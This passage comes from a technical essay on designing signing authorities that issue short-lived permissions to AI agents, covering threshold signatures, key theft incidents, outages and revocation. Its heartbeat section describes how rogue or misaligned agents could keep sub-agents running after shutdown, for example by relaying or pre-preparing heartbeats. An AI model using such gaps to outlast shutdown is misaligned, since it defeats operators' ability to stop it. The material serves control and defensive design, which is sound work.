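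Expiry should work better for agents, because their permissions do not need to stay valid for years. A thief with the example authority's key who took an inconspicuous $1 per agent per hour could collect about $1.1 billion over 460 days, but only $2.4 million if the key expired after one day. Enforcers would also need to reject any permission that outlasts the signing key's certificate. Otherwise, a thief could sign a ten-year permission minutes before the key expired.

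Retiring keys on schedule would also have made Storm-0558's stolen key useless, so an authority should automate replacement and practise it often. Daily replacement would force staff to use an offline root key every day, unless the authority added an online intermediate key, which would need its own protection.

### Isolated build systems

A build system, which turns source code into a finished program, often downloads software written by outsiders, so it's a poor place to keep a signing key. OpenAI blamed the Axios incident on two settings in its signing job. The job used a label that could later point to different code rather than an exact version, and it did not require new packages to reach a minimum age before installation.

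Pinning the package version would prevent the job from automatically installing a malicious update. A waiting period before installing new packages would give others time to discover malicious ones, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. A stronger design would use two machines. The first would download packages and build the program without access to any key. The second would run no outside code, check the finished file and submit it for signing. Malware in the Axios package would then have had no signing certificate to steal, but it could still have altered the program before the program reached the second machine.

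Induc shows why the first machine needs protection too. Building programs on a machine separate from developers' own computers would have stopped the virus, as long as that machine's compiler files were clean. A company could also build each program on two independently maintained machines and investigate any unexplained difference between the results. But the results might match if both machines used the same infected compiler.

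These protections have to cover every machine that can reach a key. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing stricter package controls in stages. The two devices infected in the TanStack attack had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the malicious package.

In an agent authority, the software that prepares permissions and applies the rules is the equivalent of the build system. A separate signing service could check each finished permission against a short list of fixed limits, such as a $100 cap and a 60-minute validity period. This service should be simple enough for engineers to review completely, and a different team should control its updates.

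### Records of what was signed

Kim and colleagues proposed that signing tools record each file they sign, when they signed it and who requested the signature, and send the record to the key's owner. The five publishers who didn't know about the abuse might then have noticed unfamiliar files. Publishers that keep keys in a cloud module already have to log every access, operation and settings change on the systems that protect those keys.

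Such a log would miss a thief who had copied the key and was signing on another computer. To catch those signatures, someone has to record them where the software or permission is used, or the enforcers have to reject anything missing from a shared log. Kim and colleagues also suggested recording signed programs in a log that outsiders could inspect. OpenAI had a partial version of this through notarization. It reviewed every notarization of software signed with its old certificates and found nothing unexpected, but the review would have missed any app never submitted for notarization.

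Records are more useful for catching an intruder who uses the module without copying its key. The module can count its signatures, and the authority can compare that count with the number of permissions its staff and software meant to issue. If the module signed 200,050 permissions in an hour and the authority's database contains only 200,000, the authority needs to account for the other 50. The two counts must come from separate systems, or an intruder could alter both.

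Neither comparison would have revealed Induc. The publishers meant to release the infected programs, and a complete log would have listed each one as an ordinary release. Someone had to examine the programs' contents to find the virus, so an authority should regularly compare a sample of its signed permissions with the original requests and the rules that applied to them.

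## Requiring several signers

However well one organization protects its key, an intruder who gets past those protections can forge permissions. If several separate signers must agree on each permission, the intruder has to compromise several of them.

Adding signers improves security only if more than one must approve each request. On the web, a certificate needs the signature of only one certificate authority on a browser's list, as DigiNotar's false Google certificate showed. Every authority added to such a list gives thieves another target. In a k-of-n scheme, at least k of the n signers must approve, so one stolen key isn't enough to authorize a request when k is at least 2.

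Shamir (1979) illustrated the tradeoff between convenience and security in *How to Share a Secret* with a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the key, signing is convenient but the key is easy to misuse. If all the executives must cooperate, misuse is hard but signing is inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require any three executives, so that a dishonest one needs two accomplices.

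An enforcer can apply a rule requiring several signers by counting separate signatures, as it might if several regulators signed each of Petrie's chip licences. In threshold signing, the signers instead hold shares of a single key and produce one signature together. The enforcer then checks that signature against one public key and doesn't need to know how many signers there are.

### Splitting a key into shares

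Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three signers should be able to use it. Someone draws a line that starts at height 7 and has a random slope, say 3, so its height at x is 7 + 3x. Each signer gets the height at a different point.

The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime number, which keeps the numbers within a fixed range. The prime here is 11, but real systems use one with dozens of digits.

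| Signer | Height of the line | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

To recover the key, signers multiply their shares by weights that depend only on who is taking part. For signers i and j, the weight of i is

λᵢ = j / (j − i).

For signers 1 and 3, λ₁ is 3/2, which equals 7 modulo 11 because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. In the same way, λ₃ is 5. The two signers then compute 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7, the key.

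Signer 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because exactly one line passes through that signer's point for each of the 11 possible keys, and all 11 keys are equally likely. To require three signers instead of two, the method replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and it uses curves of higher degree for larger groups.

In Shamir's example, each executive carries a share of the key on a magnetic card. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has tampered with the machine could copy the key.

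### Signing without rebuilding the key

FROST is a threshold signing method that never reassembles the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. A coordinator passes messages between the signers, and each signer responds twice.

The same small numbers show how it works. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 after division by 23. Numbers this small give no security, since anyone could work back from 13 to 7 by trying every power of 2. Signers 1 and 3 now sign a permission:

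1. Each signer picks a secret random number for this signature only. Suppose signer 1 picks 4 and signer 3 picks 2. Each sends the coordinator a public value computed from it, and together these values give R = 2⁴ × 2² = 64, which leaves 18 after division by 23.
2. The coordinator sends both signers the permission and the public values. Each signer hashes the permission together with R and the public key to get a number c, say 5.
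3. Each signer computes a partial signature, which is the random number plus weight × share × c, again keeping the remainder after division by 11. Signer 1 gets 4 + 7 × 10 × 5 = 354, which leaves 2. Signer 3 gets 2 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 127, which leaves 6.
4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z = 8. The finished signature is the pair (18, 8).

The enforcer checks that 2ᶻ and R × (public key)ᶜ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both 2⁸ and 18 × 13⁵ leave 3, so the signature is valid, although neither signer revealed a share and nobody calculated the key. (In the full protocol, each signer picks two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the permission and the group of signers. This blocks a forgery attack on earlier methods.)

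The random numbers hide the signers' shares. If a signer used the same numbers for several permissions, an observer could compare the partial signatures and work out that signer's share.

The spec leaves open how the signers get their shares. A trusted dealer can create the key and hand out the shares, but the dealer then knows the whole key, and so does anyone who breaks into the dealer's computer. The signers can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that no one ever has all of it. An auditor should ask which method the authority used, because the signatures look the same either way.

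FROST can produce signatures that pass as Ed25519, a common type, so enforcers that already check Ed25519 need no new software. The workload is also manageable. If three signers each reply twice per renewal, the example authority's 56 renewals a second would require about 333 replies a second. *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023) similarly proposes using FROST to divide an authority that issues credentials to vehicles.

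One uncooperative participant can spoil a FROST signing attempt, and the coordinator then has to try again with a different group. If two of five signers were sabotaging attempts, only one of the ten possible groups of three would be entirely honest, so a coordinator that didn't track who had caused trouble might need ten attempts.

### The odds of forgery and of stoppage

Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year and is out of service 1% of the time, and that these failures are independent. The percentages are invented, but they allow a comparison. If p is the chance for one signer, the chance that at least k of n are compromised is

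Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers from n. The third column of the table adds a common cause, a single fault with a 1% yearly chance of compromising every signer at once.

| Signers needed | Chance of forgery in a year | With a 1% common cause | Time unable to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only signer | 5% | 6.0% | 1% (3.7 days a year) |
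| Any one of five | 22.6% | 23.4% | practically none |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 1.7% | 0.03% (2.6 hours a year) |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.001% (5 minutes a year) |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 4.9% (18 days a year) |

Three of five does well on both measures. But the common cause raises its chance of forgery to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times what it would be otherwise. Requiring four signers instead of three would lower this only to 1.0%, whereas halving the probability of the common cause would lower it to about 0.6%. An authority that already has five signers should therefore spend any additional money on making them less alike.

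The forgery figures cover one year, but a thief could collect shares over many years. After ten years, each signer would have a 40% chance of having lost a share, and the chance that at least three of the five had lost one would be about 32%, even if the losses had no common cause.

Shamir's remedy is to replace the shares regularly without changing the key. In the small example, a new line with slope 6 also starts at 7 and gives the signers new shares of 2, 8 and 3. A thief who combined signer 1's old share, 10, with signer 3's new one, 3, would calculate a key of 8 instead of 7. With new shares every year, the ten-year risk falls from 32% to about 1.2%. The change doesn't affect enforcers because the public key stays the same. The signers must destroy their old shares, including any in backups.

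The stoppage figures leave out the coordinator. If there is only one coordinator and it is down 1% of the time, signing stops at least 1% of the time, however many signers there are. Spare coordinators are a good solution because a coordinator holds no part of the key.

Requiring every signer also means that losing one share can make the whole key unusable. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes a 2025 election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research in which three trustees each held a share of the key needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost their share, so nobody could recover the result. The association decided to repeat the vote and let any two of three trustees decrypt it. That protects against the loss of one share, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

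### Bybit: three approvals through one interface

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*.

Bybit's signers used a web interface from an outside company, Safe. The attackers, a North Korean group called Lazarus, broke into the computer of one of Safe's developers and altered the interface's code. The interface still worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered code sent a different transaction to the signer's device for signature. It then restored the original details, so the next signer probably also saw the routine transfer on the web page.

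The substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, which let them empty the wallet without further signatures. The wallet had correctly checked the signatures on the transaction, and all of them were genuine.

The signers were all Bybit employees, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, but nobody had to corrupt them or steal their keys. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that the security company Sygnia had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Three approvals gave little more protection than one because all three signers relied on the same source to see what they were approving.

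The signers could have noticed the change only on their signing devices, but the crucial part of the transaction was a long string of code that few people could interpret. Rivas and colleagues suggest devices that display transactions in readable form and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. They also point out that Bybit mostly needed to make transfers, so a simpler wallet that could only make transfers would have been safer.

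FROST doesn't solve this problem. Connolly and colleagues show that a corrupt coordinator can't forge a signature even with the help of k − 1 signers, but it can ask the honest signers to sign a harmful permission. If they sign whatever they receive, the coordinator alone can get any permission signed. The spec therefore recommends that signers check each message before signing it.

### ROCA: one faulty library in many devices

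Signers can also share a fault in the equipment that makes their keys. In 2017 researchers found a flaw, which they named ROCA, in a software library from the chip maker Infineon. The library generated RSA keys, a common type, with a hidden pattern that anyone could use to calculate the private key from the public key alone.

The library was in smartcards, security tokens and computers from many manufacturers. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number could be hundreds of times higher, according to *ROCA* (2017), published by their laboratory, CRoCS. Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017) reported that the affected products included 750,000 Estonian identity documents.

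Calculating a 2,048-bit key would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. If an authority had required three of five separate RSA signatures and all five signers had used the library, an attacker could have calculated three keys for at most about $120,000. The cost would have been the same even if the signers had worked for different companies in different countries and bought different brands of device.

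Security certification would not have revealed the flaw. Affected devices had passed FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL 5+, the two standards that publishers now rely on when they store code-signing keys. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012.

Keys from OpenSSL, a widely used software library, did not have the pattern, and neither did elliptic-curve keys made on the same Infineon chips. An authority whose signers had used a mixture of these and the weak keys would have lost only some of its keys. The researchers also published a tool that recognizes a weak key from its public half, so an auditor can check every signer's key without access to the signers' devices.

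### HAWK and the risk of sharing one algorithm

Secret sharing protects a private key from someone who steals a few shares, but not from someone who can calculate the private key from the public one, however many shares there are. If all the signers rely on one algorithm, a mathematical attack that breaks it compromises every signer.

Such an attack can appear suddenly, as it did against HAWK, an undeployed candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

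The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work of finding a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸.

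Larger HAWK keys would still have been impractical to attack, so an authority that used them would probably have had time to switch to another scheme. But an attack broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, in an hour on a laptop. An authority can't count on a warning, and AI has made it much easier to search for such attacks.

FROST has a known weakness of this kind, because a large enough quantum computer could calculate its private key from the public key. The specification states that FROST is not designed to prevent this. Replacements are still in development. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited designs whose output can be used in place of ordinary signatures. By October, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals, including several threshold versions of ML-DSA, its quantum-resistant signature standard, and one of HAWK,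 previewed after HAWK's withdrawal. NIST had not yet set deadlines for full submissions.

Until then, an authority can require two signatures on every permission, each made with a different algorithm. One could come from a FROST group and the other from separate ML-DSA signers, and the enforcer would check both. An attacker would have to break both algorithms to forge a permission, but a fault in either one would stop genuine permissions. The two algorithms should rest on different mathematics. NIST asked for new signature schemes mainly to find some not based on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, according to slides in the PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025).

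If enforcers accept either the old signature algorithm or the new one during a changeover, an attacker needs to break only the weaker one, even if each algorithm has five signers behind it. It is safer to require both signatures for a time and then stop accepting the old one on a fixed date.

Enforcers also need the second algorithm installed before an emergency. If the first algorithm is broken and enforcers still use it to verify software updates, an attacker can sign a false update as easily as the authority can sign a genuine one. Manufacturers of licensed chips should therefore include a second update key that uses a different algorithm from the start.

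### Choosing the signers

Requiring three of five signers is a reasonable starting point. An attacker needs three signers to forge a permission, and blocking one also takes three. In general, when k of n signers are required, forging takes k signers and blocking takes n − k + 1. An authority that renews permissions for hospital agents might prefer two of five, because four signers would have to be absent to block a renewal. Four of five would be safer for replacing the root key, where a few days' delay does little harm.

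The count should be of independent signers. Suppose the example authority chooses these five:

| Signer | Employer | Country | Maker of key hardware | Signing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | Netherlands | P | R |
| 2 | Company A | Netherlands | Q | S |
| 3 | Company B | Canada | P | R |
| 4 | Company B | Canada | Q | S |
| 5 | Company C | Japan | P | T |

No employer, country or signing program accounts for more than two signers, but three signers use hardware from maker P. A flaw like ROCA in P's products would let an attacker forge permissions. Moving signer 5 to a third maker fixes this at little cost.

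The table also shows that any two of the three companies can sign together, because two companies always have at least three signers between them. If the main danger is the compromise of a whole company, and each company has a 5% chance of this in a year, the chance of forgery is 0.73%, the same as when two of three signers are required, rather than the 0.12% expected for three of five. The authority gets the full benefit of requiring three of five signers only if all five have different employers. The same reasoning applies to countries, since a court or government may be able to give orders to every signer under its laws.

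Using different signing programs adds work and can add risk. Five programs need five sets of updates and reviews, and a small program that few people use may have more undiscovered flaws than a popular one. Some signers can use the same product or supplier, as long as no single one is shared by three or more. The authority should also check anything that all the signers consult, such as the register of agents. If all five look up an agent's spending cap in one database, whoever can edit that database can raise the cap and get all five signatures without compromising any signer.

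Each signer should therefore receive the original request and check it against its own copy of the register and the rules. At 56 renewals a second, only software can do this. People can approve rare changes, such as raising the $100 cap, but each person needs a device that shows in plain words the exact data it is about to sign. The device's software should not come from the company that supplies the coordinator.

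## Choosing what happens when the authority cannot be reached

An authority that requires three of five signers keeps running when one or two are down. A network fault, a software error or an attack can still cut agents and enforcers off from it, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens then. Enforcers that fail closed stop legitimate work during an outage, while enforcers that fail open let anyone who can cause an outage switch off the control.

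### Choosing by action

Using one setting for every action is usually a mistake, because the right choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do.

| | A delay does little harm | A delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo the action | Refuse, and try again later (ordering shoes the shop will take back) | Allow up to a small limit and review afterwards (rebooking a patient's transport) |
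| Nobody can undo the action | Refuse (deleting backups, sending out confidential files, copying an agent) | Refuse, unless a named person approves it by an emergency route (paying a supplier abroad for urgent medicine) |

A rough calculation can help with the less obvious cases. Suppose the authority would have refused a share q of the requests that arrive during an outage. If wrongly allowing one costs H on average, and wrongly blocking a legitimate one costs D, failing open is cheaper when

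qH < (1 − q)D.

If q is 1% and D is $5, failing open is cheaper as long as H is below $495. But attackers who know that the enforcers fail open will wait for an outage or cause one. If half the requests during that outage are forbidden, the limit on H drops to $5. The designer should therefore estimate q for an outage that an attacker has arranged rather than for an ordinary day.

After an outage on 12 June 2025, Google promised to redesign the service that checks requests to its cloud services against policies. The new design would fail open, so that requests could still go through if one of the checks failed. The service had crashed around the world when it read a new policy with blank fields, according to *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a copy of Google's incident report published by Ventrata, a customer. Failing open is reasonable for quotas that share out computing capacity.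 An agent's spending cap is also a quota, but money spent above it may be impossible to recover.

### Servers that hang or give wrong answers

An enforcer also needs a rule for deciding when the authority is out of reach. On 12 November 2020, apps on many Macs opened slowly or not at all because an Apple server had stopped responding. Macs use that server to check whether a developer's certificate is still good, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to Daring Fireball (2020), the check failed open when a Mac had no internet connection, but apparently nobody had planned for a server that the Mac could reach but never replied. The problem lasted about an hour according to The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020), and several hours according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020).

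Amazon had a similar problem in October 2025, during a long outage in US-East-1, its group of data centres in Northern Virginia. Amazon had designed its customer support site to skip a check of account details if the system behind the check failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

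An enforcer should stop waiting for the authority after a fixed time, perhaps two seconds, and treat a garbled reply as no reply. But it should obey a properly signed refusal, even if the authority then stops responding.

### How long agents can run without the authority

A signed permission is a decision the agent carries with it, so the agent can keep working while the authority is down. When an outage begins, each of the example authority's agents has between 30 and 60 minutes left. After t minutes, for t between 30 and 60, the share of agents that have stopped is

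(t − 30) / 30.

A 30-minute outage stops no agents, a 45-minute outage stops half of them, and a one-hour outage stops them all. During any outage, new agents can't start, and any action that needs its own approval has to wait.

The same buffer lets a rogue agent act for up to an hour after its last renewal. In general, with a validity period V and renewal after time R, an outage shorter than V − R stops no agents, and an agent that has been cut off can act for at most V after its last renewal.

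| Validity period | Renewal after | Signatures per second | Longest outage that stops no agent | Longest time a cut-off agent can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.3 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 56 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 167 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 333 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

Renewing every 10 minutes instead of every 30 adds 20 minutes of protection against outages without giving a rogue agent any more time, and it requires only three times as many signatures.

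*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) calculates that, at 100 calls a second, a 60-second delay in revocation could allow about 6,000 unauthorized calls. In its simulation of a bank with ten agents and three levels of delegation, about 15 operations still got through when revocation notices went out immediately, because the notices took time to arrive. When permissions also limited the number of operations, as South suggests, agents never exceeded those limits in the simulation. Such a limit also works during an outage if the enforcer can keep the count itself.

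Enforcers can also store the authority's recent answers and reuse them. The stored answer must cover the same agent, action and amount, or approval of a $20 purchase could let through one for $90. Refusals and revocations need to survive a restart of the enforcer, or a revoked agent could regain access while the authority is down.

### Chains of services and hidden dependencies

An authority usually relies on other services, such as a login provider and a database of registered agents. If it needs all three to issue a permission, each is up 99.9% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are up is

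0.999³ ≈ 0.997.

The scheme is then down for about 26 hours a year, compared with just under 9 for one service. The harm depends on how long each outage lasts. Fifty-two separate half-hour outages would stop none of the example authority's running agents, but a single 26-hour outage would stop each of them for more than 25 hours.

Some dependencies become apparent only when a service fails. During Amazon's outage, customers in every region could not use a common type of login to query Redshift, its data-warehouse service. AWS traced this to a defect that made Redshift look up users' groups in Northern Virginia, wherever the customer was. Access control is by nature a dependency that many services share. In March 2020, a fault in Google's access-management service disrupted many of its other cloud services for three and a half hours, and some administrators worked with out-of-date data for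 14 hours (Google Cloud, 2020).

### Expired certificates and missing keys

An authority's permissions can fail even when all its servers are running. Firefox accepts only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, and on 4 May 2019 a certificate behind nearly all of those signatures expired. Saint-Andre and Miller wrote in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) that Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement, but hadn't foreseen that add-ons would stop working for millions of people. In its *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), Mozilla blamed staff confusion about which certificates Firefox checked for expiry, and nobody had tested how Firefox would behave on a future date.

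Copies of Firefox rechecked their add-ons about once a day, at different times, so the failures spread gradually. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes how engineers used the delay to send out an emergency change that suspended the rechecks. They then needed a new certificate signed by the root key, which Mozilla kept offline, and an engineer had to drive to it. The first attempts produced the wrong certificate, and testing each one took an hour or two. The fix went out after almost nine hours and took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. An offline root key is still worth having, but an authority's estimate of recovery time should include the time needed to reach the key.

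Microsoft's outage of 15 March 2021 began when an automated job deleted a signing key that was still in use. Staff had marked the key to be kept for a complicated migration, but a bug made the job ignore the mark. Applications that trusted Azure Active Directory, as Entra ID was then called, fetched the new list of keys and started rejecting genuine tokens. Microsoft restored the list in just over two hours (Turscak, 2021, *Notification*), but some storage services kept using their stored copy of the bad list, and the last effects ended more than 14 hours after the outage began. The backup system Microsoft was introducing at the time was no use because it could issue tokens but not help applications check them. An auditor should ask whether a backup covers both issuing and checking tokens.

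Gmail, YouTube and other Google services went down for 47 minutes on 14 December 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. An automated quota system had cut the capacity of the service that identifies users. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports that this service fails closed when its data is out of date, and that a grace period had delayed the effect of the quota error. The example authority's 30-minute buffer could hide a fault in the same way. Its alarms should sound when renewals begin to fail, so that staff have that half hour to respond before agents stop.

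### When every agent renews at once

Amazon's outage lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, although engineers fixed the original fault in less than three hours. Two automated programs had interfered with each other and left a central database, DynamoDB, without a network address. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers could not renew its leases on them. The system needed a lease to change what a server was running, so machines that had already started kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones.

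When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to renew all the leases at once. It had so many to process that they timed out and returned to the queue before it could finish. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear their queues, and the system had its leases back by 5:28. Further backlogs delayed full recovery until the afternoon.

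The example authority could collapse in the same way. After an hour's outage, 100,000 agents request new permissions. At 500 signatures a second, the authority needs 200 seconds to answer them all, but suppose each agent stops waiting after 10 seconds. The authority has answered 5,000 agents by then, and the other 95,000 send new requests while their old ones are still in the queue. If the authority works through the queue in order, it spends the next few minutes signing permissions that no agent is waiting for.

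The usual remedy is to have each agent wait a random time before retrying and double the range of possible waits after each failure. If the first requests were spread over 10 minutes, the authority would receive about 167 a second, which it could easily handle. The authority should also discard requests from agents that have stopped waiting. Google's policy check lacked random waits during an outage in June 2025. Engineers switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting programs overloaded a database, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

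After a quick recovery, agents that all renewed within 200 seconds will all renew again half an hour later, which can cause another rush. Having each agent renew after a random interval of 20 to 30 minutes would gradually spread the renewals out again. Withdrawing a stolen key would cause the same rush, so the authority needs these measures even if its servers never fail.

Agents will also resend purchases whose outcome they never learned. Zhu and Wang give each request its own identity, so that an exact repeat returns the original receipt and spends nothing more. Without a similar safeguard, an outage could cause customers to pay twice.

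### Why browsers ignored unreachable revocation servers

Website certificates used to last for years, so browsers needed a way to check whether a certificate authority had revoked one early. Many browsers queried the authority's OCSP server when a user visited a site. But these servers were sometimes slow or down, and a hotel's Wi-Fi might block them until the guest had logged in. If browsers had failed closed, a fault at one certificate authority could have cut people off from every website that used its certificates. Browsers therefore generally ignored a check that got no answer.

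This made the check weak against the attack it was meant to stop. An attacker with a stolen website certificate normally has to intercept the victim's connection to use it, and can then usually block the revocation check too. The checks also harmed privacy because they revealed to the certificate authority which sites people visited. Fox-IT could count the victims of the false Google certificate only because their browsers had sent revocation checks to DigiNotar.

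Downloading a list of revoked certificates in advance avoids a check at each visit, but the list may be out of date. *zk-X509* (2026), a scheme for proving identity on a blockchain with existing certificates, describes how the holder of a revoked certificate could present an old list that has not yet expired. The lists are typically valid for 24 hours, and up to 72 for some Korean issuers. A list that old would be useless to the example authority, because any permission on it would already have expired.

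*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) gives designers two ways to withdraw a permission early. They can send the enforcers evidence of revocation to store, or make permissions so short-lived that this evidence isn't needed. The web is moving towards short lifetimes. Some certificate authorities now issue certificates that last only days, and the CA/Browser Forum is cutting the maximum life of ordinary certificates in stages. The authority can cut off a website by not renewing its certificate, and an attacker can't prevent that by blocking a message to the browser. The website has to renew more often, but it can do so days before the old certificate expires, so a brief outage at the authority does no harm.

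### Heartbeats for hierarchies of agents

An agent that starts many sub-agents can leave them running after its operator shuts it down. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that work only while the parent agent keeps sending a signed signal, or heartbeat:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current 10-second interval and sends it to its sub-agents.
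2. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures, that the sub-agent belongs to this parent, and that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can make these checks without contacting any authority. If the parent stops, its sub-agents can act for at most

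W + Δ + ε,

where W is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the error in the service's clock. The limit is 40 seconds with accurate clocks, and Deochake measured 39.2. A clock that is 30 seconds slow would extend it to 70.

Deochake also tested the scheme, with shorter time settings, on five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent was shut down, the agents made 48 more tool calls in about 12 seconds, then stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. In a four-level hierarchy, shutting down the top agent stopped the 48 agents below it within 16 seconds.

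If the example authority sent the heartbeats itself, one signature every 10 seconds could serve all 100,000 agents. But loyal agents would also stop within 40 seconds of losing contact, whereas they can now continue for at least half an hour. Deochake suggests a grace period for work that can't tolerate this. A 30-minute grace period would let rogue sub-agents run for 30 minutes too, so heartbeats don't remove the trade-off, but they do allow a much shorter time limit. Preparing heartbeats in advance would also let rogue sub-agents keep running, since they could go on using them after the parent stops.

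The parent becomes a single point of failure for everything below it. Someone who stole its heartbeat key could keep sub-agents alive indefinitely, and services would have to receive notice of the theft over the network before they could stop accepting the key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, but that doesn't help if the parent itself is misaligned and keeps sending heartbeats, so the operator needs a way to stop the parent without its cooperation.

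Cutting off one sub-agent is harder than Deochake suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending it heartbeats, but every sub-agent gets the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could get it from another sub-agent and keep operating. Naming the intended sub-agent in each heartbeat would fix this, but each sub-agent's heartbeat would then need its own signature.

### Operators who weaken controls to avoid outages

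People who run a system may fear being locked out of it more than they fear an intruder. A well-known example is the story that the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was once eight zeros. Tegmark and Omohundro state as fact that the code stayed that way for 15 years. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, who wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to zeros because it worried that real ones might delay a wartime launch. The US Air Force said in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair was describing events from decades earlier, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying them, so the story remains in dispute.

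Firmer evidence comes from Microsoft, which had stopped replacing keys because it feared another outage. Those replacements would have retired the key that Storm-0558 stole. Mozilla made the same choice more carefully when it suspended add-on checks. Its engineers did so openly, for one emergency, and reversed the decision when they had a fix.

Users may also want to switch off a check. After the 2020 outage, Apple promised strong protection against server failure and a setting for opting out of its security checks, 9to5Mac reported. By late September 2023, Apple had removed both promises from its support page, according to *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023).

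An auditor should look for informal workarounds, such as a permission with no expiry date, a shared administrator password or an enforcer that someone left in test mode. Staff often adopt these after an outage and may be reluctant to give them up unless they have another way to keep urgent work going.

### Reduced powers and emergency overrides

An agent whose permission expires during an outage could keep a few powers instead of stopping completely. It might still read files, reverse an unfinished task and spend up to $10 in total until the authority returns. The example authority's agents could then spend at most $1 million in total during the outage, however long it lasted. If the enforcers failed open but kept the usual $100 cap, the agents could spend $10 million every hour.

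This calculation assumes that the enforcers still share a tally of spending, which the same outage might disable. Assigning each agent's allowance to one enforcer in advance would make a shared tally unnecessary. That enforcer should renew the allowance only after it reaches the authority again, or an attacker could collect the allowance repeatedly by interrupting the connection.

For urgent, irreversible actions, a person needs an emergency override. One workable design uses a separate signing key that enforcers accept only for a short list of actions, such as buying medical supplies. Two people must sign together, each permission expires within a few hours, and the enforcer records its use for later review. The auditor's list of people who can permit an action should then include both signers and anyone who can change the list of emergency actions.

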